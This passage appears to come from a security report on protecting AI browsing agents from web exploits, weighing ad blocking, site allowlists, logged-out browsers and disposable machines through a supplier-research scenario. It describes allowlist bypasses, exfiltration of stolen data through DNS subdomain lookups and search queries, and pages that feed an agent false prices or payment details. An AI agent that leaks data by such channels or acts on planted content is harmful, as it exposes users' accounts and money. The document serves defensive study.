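An ad blocker stops the browser from contacting known advertising servers, so an exploit in an ad from those servers never reaches the browser. Chrome's limits on its agent do not provide this protection, because they hide unrelated ads from the model but the browser still loads them.

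Intellexa's Aladdin was designed to buy ad space through ordinary advertising exchanges. An ad blocker that kept the browser from contacting those exchanges would have stopped the auction, whichever front company Intellexa used. This is an inference from the leaked design, and there is little direct evidence that ad blocking works against current exploits. Malicious ads in Google's 2007 crawls tended to appear on popular sites, which suggests that ads deserve attention.

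Ad blocking would not have stopped the exploits on the altered Ukrainian websites or in the hidden frame on BlueMoon's fake think tank site, because they did not come from advertising servers. Some websites also refuse to work for visitors who block ads. If the blocker is an extension with permission to read every page, a malicious update could make it as dangerous as GemStone, so blocking on the network or in the browser itself may be safer.

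### Limits on which sites an agent may open

Restricting an agent to a short list of approved sites keeps it from reaching most exploit pages. This is practical for an agent that fills in forms on an employer's own systems, but much less so for one that does research, because the useful sites are often ones that nobody has approved yet.

Asking the user to approve each new site is more flexible, and unlike most confirmations, it happens before the page can run any code. ChatGPT's cloud browser does this by default. Users can instead let ChatGPT review addresses and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI does not recommend. But users can learn little about a page's contents from its address. They would probably approve a court's website and might approve an imitation of a supplier's.

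A list of approved sites can also fail because of a software bug. Browser Use once misread web addresses that contained a username, which let an attacker bypass its list. Trail of Bits found that a list can restrict where an agent goes without fully controlling where data goes. In one test, the researchers had an agent look up invented subdomains of an approved site, with stolen data in the subdomain names. Anyone who could observe the unencrypted lookups could read the data. The researchers also sent data out through Google searches by combining it with rare search terms whose use they could monitor.

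A list kept in the browser process may still restrict an agent after an attacker has taken over a renderer. But it does not stop that renderer from sending its own page's contents to the attacker's server, and it is useless against code that has escaped the sandbox.

### A browser without the user's accounts

An agent can use a separate browser that has never signed in to the user's accounts. Trail of Bits recommends this as a short-term measure for agents' browsing tools, because it stops the tools from reusing the user's cookies or reading the browsing history. An attacker in the renderer would then find no email session to exploit, and a deceived model could not use the browser to read the user's inbox.

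Several products can keep an agent's browsing separate from the user's existing logins. Atlas's logged-out mode uses none of the user's existing cookies, and the browser in the ChatGPT desktop app keeps its own data instead of using the user's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Claude in Chrome instead uses existing logins, which makes it useful for internal company tools.

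An agent in a separate browser without the user's logins cannot do anything that requires an account. Users can sign in again inside that browser, but an attacker could then steal those logins from it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* advises people to avoid sensitive logins and to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions. A company could also give the agent its own account with narrow permissions, such as one that can read a supplier catalog but cannot place orders.

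A separate browser on the user's own computer offers little protection once an attacker escapes the sandbox, because the attacker can then also reach the everyday browser's files. Google's *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* describes an experimental feature for this stage of an attack, which blocks some kinds of local malware from interacting with Chrome. An attacker who controls the Windows kernel, as in BlueMoon, could probably get around it.

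### Disposable machines

A disposable machine limits what attackers gain from an exploit, though the exploit can still run. The machine keeps the attackers away from the user's computer, and deleting it when the task ends also deletes their malware. HoneyMonkey relied on this protection in 2005.

The damage an attacker can do depends largely on how the machine is separated from others. Containers share a kernel, so an attacker with a suitable kernel exploit might reach every other container on the same server. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who took control of the virtual machine would still need a flaw in the software that runs it to reach the host. The machine's network connection also needs to be restricted, since attackers could use it to reach a company's internal systems.

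ChatGPT's cloud browser has some of these benefits because it runs on a separate computer, without the user's files, extensions or saved passwords. But its cookies persist between tasks, so the more sites a user signs in to, the more an attacker could steal.

Remote machines cost money to run, and some websites block them. OpenAI suggests that users open pages from those sites in their own browser, which removes the protection for those pages. Users who start from an empty machine each time also lose shopping carts, preferences and unfinished work.

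### An agent that researches suppliers

Suppose that on 2 September 2026 a purchasing manager asks an agent to find three suppliers of titanium fasteners and compare their prices. The request includes the most the company will pay. One site the agent opens imitates a real manufacturer's site, like those UNK_LateNight built, and contains an exploit chain like BlueMoon's. Chrome's fix for the first flaw will not reach users until the next day.

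In one version of the case, the agent works in the manager's own browser, on a Windows 10 computer. The site is relevant to the task, so a relevance check would probably allow it. The agent has not tried to buy anything, so no confirmation appears. The page shows a loading screen while the exploits take control of the renderer, then the Windows kernel, and finally Chrome's browser process. The page then redirects the agent to the real manufacturer's website, where the agent finds a price and adds it to the comparison.

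If the attackers install GemStone, Chrome closes and reopens with the same tabs. This might interrupt the agent, and the manager might think Chrome crashed. The attackers can then collect login cookies and record what the manager types into web pages. A program outside the sandbox can also open the manager's documents, including contracts and other suppliers' quotations.

In the other version, the agent runs in a remote virtual machine that has no accounts and exists only for this task. On Linux, BlueMoon would probably only have crashed the page, so a proper test of the defense assumes that the machine runs Windows Server 2022 and that the whole chain succeeds.

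| What the attackers can reach | The manager's own browser | Disposable machine without accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-in accounts | Email, purchasing systems and other open sessions | None |
| Passwords | Those typed into web pages from then on, and possibly saved ones | None |
| Documents | Any the manager can open | Only files from this task |
| Details of the search | The request, the price limit and the suppliers | Any of these details that are stored on the machine |
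| The agent's findings | Can read and change them | Can change what the agent sees |
| After the task | Malware remains until someone removes it | The malware disappears with the machine |

To clean up in the first version, the company has to treat the computer as compromised, end every open session, change passwords and check whether the attackers used any of the accounts. In the second, deleting the machine removes the infection, although the company should discard the results if it learns of the attack.

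The company may not learn of an attack on the browser, and using a disposable machine does not keep the agent's results accurate. The attackers could show the agent a false price or replace a supplier's contact details with their own. If the manager then sends a deposit to the wrong bank account, the company loses money even though nobody has accessed its computers. Checking payment details by telephone, using a number from an earlier contract, would guard against this.

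Links in the agent's report are another danger. A manager who clicks one to read more about the fasteners opens the same page in the everyday browser, where the exploit can run again and may reach the manager's accounts and files. The manager should open those links in a disposable browser too, at least until the everyday browser has the latest fixes.
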